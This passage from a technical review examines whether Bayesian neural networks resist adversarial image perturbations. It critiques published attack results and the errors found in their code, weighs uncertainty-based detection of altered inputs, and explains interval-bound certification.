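| MNIST, HMC | 85.0% | 96.0% | 97.0% |
| MNIST, variational inference | 95.6% | 93.6% | 93.8% |
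| Fashion-MNIST, HMC | 81.2% | 84.8% | 82.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST, variational inference | 74.4% | 83.4% | 91.6% |

Carbone and colleagues read the table as support for their theory. If the expected gradient vanishes, FGSM and PGD have no gradient to follow, and random signs may well do more damage. This is coherent as a claim about gradient attacks, but it is not evidence that the networks withstand small perturbations. The allowed radius includes random-sign perturbations, so the HMC network's robust accuracy on these MNIST images cannot be above 85.0%. Its 97.0% accuracy under PGD is no lower than the clean accuracy of about 95% that Carbone and colleagues report for their HMC networks on MNIST, which suggests that PGD did almost nothing. When a gradient attack does less damage than random perturbations, the usual diagnosis is gradient masking.

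### The re-evaluation and its radius

Feng and colleagues tested the corrected attack on an HMC network that was 95.9% accurate on clean MNIST images. They measured a robust accuracy of 11.6% under FGSM and 2.2% under PGD. For variational inference, they measured 51.5% under FGSM and 0.07% under PGD.

A table lists these figures next to the original 96% and 97% without giving a radius. The re-evaluation probably used three times the radius of the original test, so the attack was probably not the only change. According to the appendix, the corrected attack brings MNIST accuracy to nearly 0% at a radius of 0.3, which is also the default in the original code reprinted there.

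Robust accuracy can only fall as the perturbation radius grows, so a network with 2.2% robust accuracy at 0.3 might have 5% or 80% at 0.1. The re-evaluation is convincing evidence that the original attack code was faulty and that the HMC network has no useful robustness at 0.3, the standard radius for MNIST, but it does not measure the network's robust accuracy at 0.1. Anyone with the posterior samples could do so by running the corrected attack at both radii.

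Feng and colleagues also discuss a 2021 paper by Wicker and colleagues whose code had the same two errors in its gradient and softmax. The paper reported a robust accuracy of 40% for HMC on Fashion-MNIST at a radius of 0.1, which Feng and colleagues say falls to around 6% after correction. Both figures are for the same radius, but the 6% seems to come from Feng and colleagues' own HMC network, which scored 6.7% in the same setting, so the two figures may be for different networks.

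### The journal version's figures

The 2025 journal paper by Bortolussi and colleagues is the closest thing to a reply to Feng and colleagues, although it does not cite them. It replaces the 2020 table with new results for networks with one hidden layer of 512 units, and adds a network trained by gradient descent. The radius is 0.1 for MNIST and 0.05 for Fashion-MNIST. The last column shows results for the Carlini–Wagner attack, a slower method that treats the search for a perturbation as a general optimisation problem.

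| Data and training method | Clean | FGSM | PGD | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, HMC | 91.4% | 87.6% | 86.4% | 85.9% |
| MNIST, variational inference | 97.4% | 62.3% | 50.8% | 51.2% |
| MNIST, gradient descent | 98.4% | 37.6% | 33.4% | 35.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST, HMC | 82.8% | 66.1% | 63.9% | 65.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST, variational inference | 86.2% | 62.2% | 58.1% | 58.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST, gradient descent | 89.1% | 51.0% | 41.0% | 43.2% |

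These results look more reliable than those of 2020 because PGD, the stronger attack, now lowers accuracy more than FGSM in every row. On MNIST, PGD lowered the HMC network's accuracy by 5 points and the gradient-descent network's by 65.

The size of the gap is still open to doubt. Bortolussi and colleagues computed the expected gradient from 50 posterior samples, so they again attacked the average loss. This weakens the attacks on both Bayesian networks but not the attack on the gradient-descent network, which has only one gradient. The paper does not report the random-sign test that exposed the problem in 2020.

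The baseline also has no stated prior, and the hyperparameter table lists no weight decay for it, so part of the gap may come from the prior. The HMC network is also 7 points less accurate on clean MNIST images. A network that fits the data less closely often has a smoother output, so a MAP network with the same prior and the same 91.4% accuracy might do nearly as well under attack.

### Corrected attacks on new networks

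Feng and colleagues also trained their own Bayesian networks and attacked the loss of the averaged prediction. The table shows their results for a small convolutional network at a perturbation radius of 0.3 for MNIST and 0.1 for Fashion-MNIST. Function-space variational inference, a newer method, applies the variational objective to the network's outputs instead of its weights.

| Method | MNIST clean | MNIST FGSM | MNIST PGD | Fashion clean | Fashion FGSM | Fashion PGD |
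|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 99.26% | 21.4% | 0.57% | 92.3% | 32.8% | 6.7% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 99.39% | 10.2% | 0.52% | 93.0% | 18.5% | 5.4% |
| Variational inference | 99.21% | 2.6% | 0.64% | 92.6% | 14.0% | 5.5% |
| Function-space variational inference | 99.27% | 41.9% | 0.60% | 92.6% | 23.9% | 5.5% |
| Deterministic network | 99.34% | 37.2% | 1.10% | 92.3% | 34.7% | 8.0% |

Projected gradient descent (PGD) attacks succeeded against every network, and the deterministic network did slightly better than the Bayesian ones on both datasets. For a larger residual network on CIFAR-10, PGD at a radius of 8/255 reduced accuracy to between 4.2% and 5.3% for three Bayesian versions and to 4.7% for the deterministic version.

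One-step attacks such as FGSM can make a network look more robust than it is. On MNIST, function-space variational inference had the highest accuracy under FGSM, at 41.9%, but its accuracy fell to 0.60% under PGD, a multi-step attack.

At these radii the test cannot separate the methods well, because every network's robust accuracy is close to zero. A real advantage at 0.05 or 0.1 could disappear by 0.3. Feng and colleagues therefore repeated the attacks at smaller radii, while varying the prior variance, learning rate, weight decay and number of training epochs. They plotted the range of robust accuracy for each method and saw no marked advantage for Bayesian networks. At small radii, the results varied substantially with the random seed and the training settings, for deterministic networks too. These results are the best available answer to the journal version's table, which compares one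 setting per method. If ordinary changes in training can greatly change a network's robust accuracy, the gap between one HMC network and one gradient-descent network is weak evidence about the effect of averaging.

Two older studies had similar results. According to Feng and colleagues, Arno Blaas compared HMC with a deterministic network on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST in a 2021 doctoral thesis and found no difference in robustness, and Uchendu and colleagues claimed only a marginal improvement from variational inference in larger convolutional networks.

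### How good was the HMC?

Feng and colleagues' HMC result is especially important because defenders of Bayesian robustness can attribute a failure of variational inference or dropout to a poor approximation. But the details of the HMC run are unclear. According to the appendix, the run used 10,000 of the 60,000 MNIST training images and reached a test accuracy of around 96%, but the results table gives 99.26%. These figures can hardly describe the same network. The appendix also mentions HMC only for MNIST, while the table includes an HMC network for Fashion-MNIST. Perhaps the appendix describes an earlier run.

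The network's size is also uncertain. Feng and colleagues give it as 100,000 parameters, but the layers they list for their convolutional network add up to at least 430,000. If HMC used a smaller network than the other methods, the comparison with the deterministic network in the same table is not entirely fair.

The samples may be near-copies of one network, in which case their average would behave much like a point estimate. According to the appendix, each new sample followed 20 simulation steps of size 0.001, and the run discarded the first 100 samples and kept the next 100. With the usual unit mass, a weight that the data don't constrain moves by about 0.02 per sample, or roughly 0.3 over the whole run. For the journal version's attack results, Bortolussi and colleagues used 20 steps of size 0.025, which moves such a weight 25 times as far between samples, and kept 250 samples.

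The two sides may have tested different things under the name of HMC. One network, which had high clean accuracy and almost no robustness at 0.3, may have stayed close to its starting point. The other, which had lower clean accuracy and high robustness at 0.1 against a weaker attack, probably covered much more of the posterior. Feng and colleagues leave open whether larger networks trained with HMC would be as vulnerable as theirs. A test on the samples that Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues published, which took far more computation to produce, would be more informative than either existing test.

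### Searching without gradients

If a gradient attack fails because its gradient is uninformative, an attack that needs no gradient may succeed. Yuan, Wicker and Laurenti tried three such attacks in *Gradient-Free Adversarial Attacks for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021). Wicker and Laurenti also co-wrote the 2020 paper with Carbone.

The genetic algorithm starts with random perturbations inside the allowed radius and scores each by the loss it causes. It then draws random pairs, keeps the higher-scoring member of each pair, combines the winners to make new perturbations, and randomly alters some of them. After many rounds, it returns the highest-scoring perturbation.

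The second attack, zeroth-order optimisation (ZOO), estimates the gradient by nudging the input and watching the loss:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i}\approx\frac{L(x+he_i)-L(x-he_i)}{2h}$$

where $e_i$ changes only pixel $i$ and $h$ is a small number. The third attack trains an ordinary network to imitate the Bayesian network's predictions, then runs a gradient attack on the imitation.

Yuan and colleagues applied these attacks to MNIST networks with one hidden layer, trained with five inference methods, at a radius of 0.1. All the networks were at least 95% accurate on clean images. The HMC networks stayed about 95% accurate under PGD, but the genetic algorithm fooled them on up to 40% of the images that PGD had failed on, which would leave a worst-case robust accuracy of roughly 57%. The imitation attack also did considerably better than PGD, even though its search for a perturbation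 did not use the Bayesian network. On Fashion-MNIST at a radius of 0.05, the genetic algorithm improved on PGD by up to 30% for HMC.

A genetic algorithm is normally an inefficient way to search 784 dimensions, so its success suggests that PGD usually failed because it had a bad gradient, not because the network was hard to fool. PGD was also weak in this test because it took only five steps per attack. The results matter for the dispute because they use the original radius of 0.1 and show that HMC networks of this kind can be much less robust than a PGD score of 95% or 97% implies. Yuan and colleagues note that the remaining robustness was well above the levels usually reported for networks trained by gradient descent.

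Results for the other inference methods fit the same explanation, that PGD works where the gradients are informative. The accuracy of SWAG, which stays close to the path of gradient descent, fell to about 10% under PGD on MNIST. On Fashion-MNIST, PGD was the strongest attack on every approximate method except HMC.

ZOO did no better than PGD against HMC on MNIST. The journal version by Bortolussi and colleagues nevertheless relies on ZOO, an easier test than the genetic algorithm, to argue that Bayesian robustness extends beyond gradient attacks. It found that ZOO was much less effective on Bayesian networks than on deterministic ones, and that HMC was the most robust. But ZOO shares some of PGD's weaknesses. If the loss rounds to the same number at $x+he_i$ and $x-he_i$, ZOO's estimated derivative is zero, just like the gradient PGD computes. The ZOO experiments also used a different radius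 for each training method, so their results can't be used to rank the methods.

### Borrowing a perturbation from another network

Däubener and colleagues proposed a fast attack that avoids sampling. They set every weight to its posterior mean, computed an FGSM perturbation for that single network, and used it on the Bayesian one. For their variational networks, this was about as strong as FGSM with five posterior samples on MNIST and seven on Fashion-MNIST. On MNIST it took 88 milliseconds per batch, compared with 366 for the five-sample attack. PGD on the mean network worked less well, because the extra steps fitted the perturbation to peculiarities of that network that the averaged prediction did not share. PGD with several posterior samples per step was stronger.

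In two-class problems with a last-layer Laplace approximation, the network with the posterior mean weights is the MAP network, and it assigns the same labels as the exact average. An attacker can therefore ignore the posterior and use only the MAP network.

Transferred perturbations can also make a Bayesian network look far more robust than it is. Pang, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks Against Different Types of Attacks*, trained an ordinary convolutional network and several Bayesian versions of it to recognise German traffic signs. They generated every adversarial image against the ordinary network, then tested all the networks on those images. The results below are for a nominal $\ell_\infty$ radius of 0.10 and give the range across the Bayesian versions.

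| Attack | Traffic signs, ordinary | Traffic signs, Bayesian | Aircraft, ordinary | Aircraft, Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 2.4% | 73–79% | 1.8% | 21–28% |
| FGSM | 28.8% | 53–60% | 45.4% | 56–63% |
| SPSA | 3.3% | 3.8% | 49.7% | 60–67% |

Pang and colleagues concluded that Bayesian networks are remarkably robust, but they tested every network with attacks designed for one ordinary network. Any separately trained network would probably have an advantage over the one targeted, and the experiment lacks the natural control, a second ordinary network with different random starting weights. The FGSM results support this interpretation. PGD was much stronger than FGSM against the ordinary network but weaker than FGSM when transferred to the Bayesian traffic-sign networks, as we would expect if PGD's extra steps fitted the perturbation more tightly to its original target.

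Even so, the transferred images set an upper limit on robust accuracy. The aircraft task has two classes, aircraft or no aircraft, so random guessing would average 50%. The Bayesian networks classified at most 28% of the PGD images correctly, even though the attacker made those images without using the Bayesian networks.

SPSA, another attack that estimates gradients from the network's outputs, defeated every traffic-sign network. But its perturbations had an average $\ell_\infty$ size of 0.29, almost three times the nominal radius of 0.10, so the result doesn't measure robustness at that radius.

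### Deep ensembles

If averaging itself protects a classifier, a deep ensemble should gain some of the same protection without a posterior. *Bayesian Low-Rank LeArning (Bella)* (2024) used $\ell_\infty$ FGSM attacks on CIFAR-10 to compare its own method with a deep ensemble and with Stein variational gradient descent (SVGD), which trains several networks together and pushes them apart. Bella makes low-rank changes to one network and needs few resources beyond those for that network alone. The ensemble and SVGD were only slightly more resistant than Bella, and the paper attributes the difference to the greater diversity of their weights. This is weak evidence that diversity helps a little, since FGSM was the only attack.

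*Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) compares an ordinary convolutional network, a Bayesian network, an ensemble and a network that predicts sets of classes. Under FGSM on MNIST, the Bayesian network was more accurate at small radii, but its accuracy dropped sharply at larger ones. On CIFAR-10, the set-predicting network was the most robust as the perturbations grew. The MNIST result is compatible with both sides of the dispute, since the Bayesian network could have a real advantage at small radii and still collapse by a radius of 0.3.

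The same work also ran PGD with ten steps of size 1/255, which can move a pixel by at most 0.039 from the original image. Allowing a larger radius therefore doesn't change the attack unless it starts from a random point, and the attack cannot test robustness at 0.1 or 0.3. To cover a radius of 0.3 in 40 steps, an attack needs steps of at least 0.0075, about twice the size used here.

Neither comparison tests an ensemble against HMC under a multi-step attack on the averaged prediction. Carbone's thesis found that deep ensembles did not improve robustness, while Carbone and colleagues reported a large improvement from HMC. If both findings held under a corrected attack at a small radius, they would be evidence that the effect is specific to the posterior. But so far the HMC finding comes from attacks that follow the wrong gradient.

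### Attacks designed for Bayesian predictions

Recent work has mostly stopped assuming that Bayesian networks are robust by default. Arce and colleagues write that robustness is "not actually guaranteed", citing Feng and colleagues, and design attacks specifically for Bayesian models. One of them moves a predicted mean $m(x)$ towards a value $G$ that the attacker has chosen, by minimising $(m(x)-G)^2$. The gradient is

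$$2\,\big(m(x)-G\big)\,\nabla_xm(x)$$

Both factors are averages over the posterior. Estimating them from the same weight samples would bias the estimate of their product, because their sampling errors would be correlated. Arce and colleagues therefore draw a separate set of samples for each factor at every step. The method requires only the ability to sample predictions, so it works with both HMC and variational inference, and for both regression and classification.

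*A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* uses stronger attacks than most of the early studies. It tests variational networks on MNIST with 50 steps of $\ell_2$ PGD, and with a two-stage attack adapted from Feng and colleagues that targets the prediction for 25 steps and its uncertainty for 25. The networks it aims to make robust are trained on attacked inputs and do not rely on posterior averaging alone.

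## Whether predictive uncertainty reveals altered inputs

When a classifier mislabels an attacked image, unusually high uncertainty in its prediction may still serve as a warning signal. In a Bayesian network, uncertainty can be measured by how much the predictions of its sampled networks differ, a measure that a point-estimate network lacks. Early studies found that these differences grew under attack. Later attacks removed most of the warning signal in several approximate Bayesian networks, and part of it in a network trained with HMC.

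### Entropy and its two parts

Let $P_k$ be the averaged probability of class $k$. The predictive entropy is

$$H(P)=-\sum_kP_k\log P_k$$

It is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when all classes are equally probable. With $p^{(s)}$ for the class probabilities from weight sample $s$, it splits into two parts:

$$H(P)=\frac1S\sum_{s=1}^SH\big(p^{(s)}\big)+I$$

The data uncertainty is the average of each sample's entropy. The remainder $I$ is the model uncertainty, also known as the mutual information between the label and the weights. It is zero when all the samples give the same probabilities, so it is always zero for a point-estimate network. The table shows three cases with two samples and two classes.

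| Input | Correct class, sample 1 | Correct class, sample 2 | Total entropy | Data uncertainty | Model uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous digit | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Unfamiliar image | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.693 | 0.056 | 0.637 |
| Attack that fools both samples | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0 |

Model uncertainty can distinguish the ambiguous digit from the unfamiliar image, which total entropy cannot do. Neither measure detects the attack that fools both samples. Smith and Gal (2018) point out in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection* that model uncertainty can never exceed total entropy. An attacker who raises the averaged probability of a wrong class to 0.99 therefore also limits model uncertainty to at most 0.056 nats when there are two classes.

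### Rejection by threshold

The simplest detector rejects every input whose entropy is above a threshold $\tau$. Selective accuracy is the accuracy on the inputs it keeps. Feng and colleagues used a test set in which half the images were clean and half were attacked. They lowered the threshold to reject 1%, 2% and so on up to 99% of the images, and averaged the selective accuracy over these rates.

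If the network labels every clean image correctly and every attacked one wrongly, random rejection gives an average accuracy of 50%. Feng and colleagues put the ideal at 87.5%, for a detector that rejects all the attacked images first, and the worst case at 12.5%, for one that rejects all the clean images first. Both figures are based on accuracy changing linearly as the rejection rate rises from 0% to 50%, but it actually follows a curve. For example, after an ideal detector rejects 25 of every 100 images, 50 clean and 25 attacked ones remain, so accuracy is 67%, not 75%. The exact limits are about 85% and 15%, and none of the published scores is below 15%.

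### The early detection results

In *Adversarial Phenomenon in the Eyes of Bayesian Deep Learning* (2017), Rawat, Wistuba and Nicolae trained four kinds of Bayesian network on MNIST, including variational inference and Monte Carlo dropout. They used FGSM to attack the loss of the prediction averaged over 100 weight samples. As the perturbation grew, accuracy fell quickly, while total entropy and model uncertainty rose. They concluded that Bayesian networks could be used to detect adversarial images.

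Uncertainty rose in much the same way under Gaussian noise, so the rise did not distinguish an attack from camera noise. One of the four networks was also highly confident about images of pure noise whose pixel statistics matched those of MNIST. More importantly, FGSM is a single-step attack that is not designed to keep uncertainty low.

Smith and Gal then tested photographs of cats and dogs. They took a large network trained on ImageNet, replaced its last layer and applied dropout only to that layer, with 20 passes per prediction. They compared the same trained weights with dropout on and off at prediction time, which isolates the effect of averaging better than comparing two separately trained networks. The scores below give the probability that an attacked image has a higher uncertainty than an unattacked one, so 0.5 is chance. The attacks have an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 5/255. The basic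 iterative method is a variant of PGD, and the momentum version also carries part of each step's direction into the next.

| Attack | Total entropy, dropout off | Total entropy, dropout on | Model uncertainty, dropout on |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.56 |
| Basic iterative method | 0.32 | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| Momentum iterative method | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.66 |

Only model uncertainty distinguished attacked images from originals better than chance. Total entropy was misleading because, under the basic iterative method, the network was more certain about the attacked image than the original in 93% of pairs. Smith and Gal wrote that dropout makes a network harder to attack, but in this experiment the basic iterative method changed 90% of predicted labels with dropout on and 76% with it off.

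Feng and colleagues found two faults in the code that together made the detector look better than it was. Batch normalisation rescales a layer's outputs, and after training it should use fixed averages from the training data. The code left it in training mode, so it used the current batch's averages instead. Because the code also processed clean, noisy and attacked images in separate batches, an image's uncertainty could depend on which group it belonged to.

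The other fault affected the noisy images, which counted as unattacked in the test. Their pixel values covered a range of about 255, but the code clipped them to between 0 and 1. This erased most of their content and made them look very similar, and model uncertainty on them was very low. The detector therefore accepted them easily, which improved its score. The attack also applied the softmax twice.

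After Feng and colleagues corrected these errors, selective accuracy stayed flat or fell as the detector rejected more images, and model uncertainty did no better than total entropy. They also tried a stronger attack, which first made the network misclassify images with dropout off, then lowered its uncertainty over 40 steps with dropout on. This attack reduced accuracy to 2% and defeated the detector.

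### Attacking the label and the uncertainty

Feng and colleagues designed a two-stage attack called PGD+ for their own networks. The first 40 steps push the averaged prediction away from its original label. The next 40 start from the resulting image and lower the total entropy while staying within the allowed region around the original image. The attacker doesn't need the correct label. The table shows average selective accuracy at a radius of 0.3 for MNIST and 0.1 for Fashion-MNIST.

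| Method | MNIST, FGSM | MNIST, PGD | MNIST, PGD+ | Fashion-MNIST, PGD+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 86.7% | 63.2% | 60.2% | 41.3% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 83.3% | 24.6% | 27.3% | 28.9% |
| Variational inference | 75.0% | 35.3% | 20.3% | 24.9% |
| Function-space variational inference | 88.5% | 38.8% | 17.5% | 24.2% |

The FGSM scores are high partly because some attacked images were still classified correctly. With function-space variational inference, this was true of 42% of the attacked MNIST images, so even random rejection would have scored about 71%. Still, every method beat its own random baseline under FGSM, which agrees with what Rawat and colleagues found.

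Ordinary PGD attacked only the label, but it still defeated three of the four detectors on MNIST because the loss keeps rising after the label changes. Suppose a two-class network gives a clean image a probability of 0.98 for the correct class, with an entropy of 0.10. As the attack lowers this probability to 0.5, entropy rises to 0.69. By the time the probability reaches 0.01, entropy has fallen to 0.06, and the network is more certain about the attacked image than about the clean one. A single FGSM step often ends in the uncertain region between the classes, while PGD has enough steps to pass through it. A smaller radius might stop PGD there too, and Feng and colleagues suggest testing how detection varies with the radius.

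These failures should lower expectations for other detectors too. Feng and colleagues cite Florian Tramèr's 2022 result that anyone with a reliable detector could in principle turn it into a robust classifier, though only with an impractical amount of computation. Claims that a detector is reliable therefore need as much scrutiny as claims that a classifier is robust.

### Why HMC kept some of its signal

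On MNIST, HMC's score of 60.2% is about 30% of the way from random rejection to the ideal, so Feng and colleagues describe it poorly when they say that all the methods fail and come close to the minimum. On Fashion-MNIST, however, HMC did worse than random rejection.

One explanation is that HMC samples differ more from one another, so it is harder for an attacker to make them all predict the same wrong label. Suppose an attack makes eight of ten samples give a wrong class a probability of 0.99, while the other two still give the correct class 0.99. The predicted label is wrong, but the entropy is 0.51, about nine times that of a clean image on which all ten samples are 99% confident. To avoid detection, the attacker must also change the predictions of the other two samples.

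Gal and Smith found evidence for this explanation in a separate 2018 study. They generated images of the digits 0, 1 and 4 from a model with a known density, so they knew how typical each image was. HMC's model uncertainty was high where the density was low. On ordinary MNIST, dropout had "holes", regions far from the data where its model uncertainty was near zero but HMC's was not. Combining several dropout networks filled some of the holes.

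They also attacked an HMC network and a deterministic one with the momentum iterative method. When the attack radius rose from 0.1 to 0.2, the average predictive entropy on attacked images rose from 0.47 to 0.59 for HMC but fell from 0.45 to 0.03 for the deterministic network. The attack used a new posterior sample for each gradient, which made the gradients noisy. It was designed only to change the predicted label, not to lower the entropy. Random noise of size 0.2 changed 23% of HMC's labels and 3% of the deterministic network's. These results fit the finding that HMC leaves weights random in directions absent from the training images. Those weights would make the posterior samples disagree about an altered image and make their average prediction less accurate.

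It is less clear that this explains the 60.2%. The HMC chain of Feng and colleagues took small steps, so it may have produced similar networks that would not disagree much. Their HMC network was also less confident in general. Its average log loss over the accepted images was 0.20 on clean MNIST images, against 0.02 or less for the other methods, and 4.5 under PGD+, against 10 or more. This pattern could arise without any disagreement if each sampled network were less confident on its own. Reporting data and model uncertainty separately would settle the question, but the experiments used only total entropy.

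The attack may also have been too weak. It lowered the entropy of ten weight samples at each step, while the final prediction used 100, so some of the remaining 90 may have still favored the correct label. A stronger attack could only reduce the 60.2%. The other methods also don't improve steadily with better inference, since function-space variational inference, the most advanced approximation in the test, scored lowest under PGD+ on both datasets.

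### Shifting the whole predictive distribution

Arce and colleagues generalised these attacks by letting the attacker choose a complete target distribution $\pi_A(y)$ for the prediction. The attacker then solves

$$\min_{\lVert x'-x\rVert\le\varepsilon}\mathrm{KL}\big[\pi_A(y)\,\|\,p(y\mid x',D)\big]$$

If $\pi_A$ puts all its probability on one wrong class, the result is the usual attack towards a chosen label. An attack with a uniform $\pi_A$ makes the network uncertain about an image it would otherwise classify confidently.

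They tested this attack on Bayesian linear regression models fitted to three real datasets. The target had twice the mean and four times the variance of the original prediction. The table shows the remaining divergence from the target for three $\ell_2$ radii. A divergence of zero would mean the attack succeeded completely.

| Dataset | No attack | Radius 0.2 | Radius 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wine quality | 20.0 | 11.3 | 8.4 |
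| Building energy use | 31.5 | 24.4 | 15.8 |
| California house prices | 4.0 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

They then attacked a small Bayesian neural network, with three hidden units, that predicts wine quality. For one wine, a perturbation of radius 0.7 raised the predicted probability of a quality score above 7.5 from almost zero to more than 0.9. The attack also increased the variance, as intended. Attacks on this network remained effective when the attackers did not know its architecture, or had only a third of its training data.

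Arce and colleagues used variational inference to train a classifier with two hidden layers of ten units on MNIST. Before any attack, its predictive entropy was low on the digits and higher on notMNIST, a set of images of the letters A to J. They then perturbed the digits to raise the entropy and the letters to lower it. At an $\ell_2$ radius of 0.5, either attack nearly removed the difference in entropy between the two sets. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a perturbation of that size spread evenly over the image changes each pixel by only about 0.018.

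Raising entropy was easier than lowering it. If a system sends uncertain images to human reviewers, an attacker could overwhelm the reviewers by altering ordinary images that the network would otherwise have classified correctly.

Attacks on uncertainty can also fail. In linear regression with known noise variance $\sigma^2$, the predictive variance is

$$x^\top\Lambda^{-1}x+\sigma^2$$

where $\Lambda$ grows with the amount of training data. The attacker controls $x$ but not $\sigma^2$. In one synthetic example, Arce and colleagues used 700 training points, two independent inputs with standard deviation 1, and $\sigma^2=1$. To quadruple the variance from near the centre of the data, an attacker would have to move about 46 standard deviations. With ten training points, the distance is about six. A classifier gives the attacker more opportunity, because its data uncertainty also changes with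 the image and is high near every decision boundary.

### Inputs not designed to evade detection

Predictive uncertainty can be very informative when nobody is trying to deceive the network. Feng and colleagues mixed MNIST digits with equal numbers of clothing images, all of which count as errors for a digit classifier. The four Bayesian methods scored between 83.9% and 84.1%, close to the ideal of about 85%. They scored between 75% and 78% on Fashion-MNIST mixed with digits. But after PGD lowered the predictive entropy on the clothing images, the MNIST scores fell to 47.2% for HMC and to between 15% and 20% for the others.

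These tests had no point-estimate baseline, so they don't show how much of the success came from the posterior. Smith and Gal show more clearly what model uncertainty adds. They blended pairs of MNIST digits with an image-generating model, which produced realistic but ambiguous digits, and by averaging pixels, which produced two overlaid digits unlike anything in the training data. Total entropy was high for both kinds of blend, but model uncertainty was high mainly for the overlaid digits. A user could relabel the ambiguous digits and investigate the source of the overlaid ones.

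Recent reports that uncertainty rises under attack call for the same caution as the early ones. *Attribution Graphs and Causal Probing for Mechanistic Discovery and Bias Repair* (2025) reports that dropout uncertainty in a classifier of facial attributes rose sharply under FGSM, the basic iterative method and PGD, and recommends using it to flag anomalous inputs. Those attacks target the label, but an attacker who knows about the flag can also target the uncertainty.

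Detecting altered inputs does not require a posterior over weights. *USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) compares a batch of incoming images with a set of clean ones, measuring how widely the network's internal features are spread and how they respond to added Gaussian noise. The test detected attacks with an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 4/255 almost every time, using batches of only ten images, and the paper reports that it withstood an attack designed to evade it. However, the test works only on whole batches, not single images, and a harmless change in the incoming images can also trigger it.

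## Verified bounds, priors and robust training

Verification computes a bound on the output that holds for every input within the radius, so no attack within that radius can succeed on an image that passes. A failed attack is weaker evidence, because a different attack might still succeed. For a Bayesian network, one must first decide whether to bound the outputs of the individual sampled networks or their average.

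### Two meanings of safe

Wicker, Patane and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks*, define both. Let $B$ be the set of all inputs within the radius. Probabilistic robustness is the posterior probability that a sampled network is safe on the whole of $B$:

$$P_{\text{safe}}=P\big(\hat y_\theta(x')=y\ \text{ for all } x'\in B\,\big|\,D\big)$$

where $\hat y_\theta$ is the label that the network with weights $\theta$ predicts. Decision robustness requires the label of the averaged prediction to stay correct on the whole of $B$.

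Either can hold without the other. Suppose a two-class posterior consists of three equally probable networks. The table below shows the probability of the correct class for the three worst images in $B$.

| Perturbed image | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 | Averaged prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.63 |
| B | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.63 |
| C | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.63 |

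Each network misclassifies one image, so $P_{\text{safe}}$ is 0, but the averaged prediction is always correct. Now suppose that the first two networks give the correct class a probability of at least 0.55 everywhere in $B$, and that on one image both give it 0.55 while the third gives it 0.05. Then $P_{\text{safe}}$ is 2/3, but the averaged probability on that image is 0.38, so the predicted label is wrong.

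A high $P_{\text{safe}}$ guarantees the label of the averaged prediction only if the safe networks favour the correct class by some margin. If a share $P$ of the posterior gives the correct class probability $\tau$ or more throughout $B$, the averaged probability of that class is at least $P\tau$. A share of 70% with $\tau=0.8$ guarantees 0.56, which is above one half and so keeps the label, but with $\tau=0.5$ no share below 100% guarantees it.

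### Boxes of inputs and boxes of weights

Interval propagation computes with ranges instead of single numbers. In an ordinary network, only the inputs start as ranges. A pixel at 0.5 with a radius of 0.1 becomes $[0.4,0.6]$. Wicker and colleagues also give the weights ranges, by drawing a weight sample and placing a box around it. The product of a weight in $[-0.1,0.3]$ and that pixel is smallest and largest at endpoints of the two ranges. The four endpoint products are −0.04, −0.06, 0.12 and 0.18, so the product lies in $[-0.06,0.18]$. Adding the ranges of all the products bounds a hidden unit's input, and applying ReLU to the two endpoints bounds its output. Repeating this layer by layer bounds the logits, and from them the class probabilities, for every input in $B$ and every weight setting in the box.

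With several weight boxes $R_i$ that do not overlap, the averaged prediction satisfies

$$p(y\mid x',D)\;\ge\;\sum_iP(R_i)\min_{x\in B,\;\theta\in R_i}p(y\mid x,\theta)\qquad\text{for all }x'\in B$$

where $P(R_i)$ is the posterior probability of the box. Weights outside the boxes count as if they gave the correct class a probability of zero. If the sum is above 0.5, the label cannot change.

The bound can be far too low because interval arithmetic does not account for two quantities coming from the same source. If a unit subtracts a hidden output in $[0.4,0.6]$ from an exact copy of itself, the true result is 0, but the computed range is $[-0.2,0.2]$. Such errors grow from layer to layer. Wicker and colleagues also use a version that propagates linear functions instead of constants, which is usually tighter but slower.

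The bound is also loose because the formula finds the worst input separately for each weight box, although an attacker has to choose one input for all of them. In the table above, each network's minimum is 0.10, so the bound is 0.10, but the averaged prediction never falls below 0.63. The method therefore misses the robustness that averaging provides when the sampled networks have different weak points. Dividing $B$ into smaller regions and bounding each one would capture some of that robustness, but would take much more computation.

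### Certified radii

Wicker and colleagues used variational inference to train a network with one hidden layer of 128 units on MNIST. On 1,000 test images, the average lower bound for the correct class stayed above 0.5 up to an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 0.075, though the bound for some images falls below 0.5 at smaller radii. They also tested other architectures, and the gap between the largest radius they could prove safe and the smallest they could prove unsafe grew as networks became wider or deeper.

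They also bounded confidence on images from outside the training classes. For clothing images shown to the digit network, they certified that no perturbation up to a radius of 0.06 could raise the network's confidence above 0.4. Such a guarantee rules out the attacks on uncertainty described in the previous section.

The largest network was a convolutional one with 471,000 weights, which distinguished two kinds of German traffic sign. At a radius of 2/255, 53.8% of 250 test images were certified as correctly classified, but the network's accuracy on clean images was only 72%. A version with 98% clean accuracy yielded no certificates of robustness or uncertainty.

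The two versions of the traffic-sign network differed in robust training, which builds worst-case bounds into the likelihood. The MNIST network was also trained this way. Both traffic-sign versions were Bayesian, so averaging doesn't explain why certification worked for only one of them. The failure to certify the accurate version doesn't prove that it was fragile, since the bounds may have been too loose.

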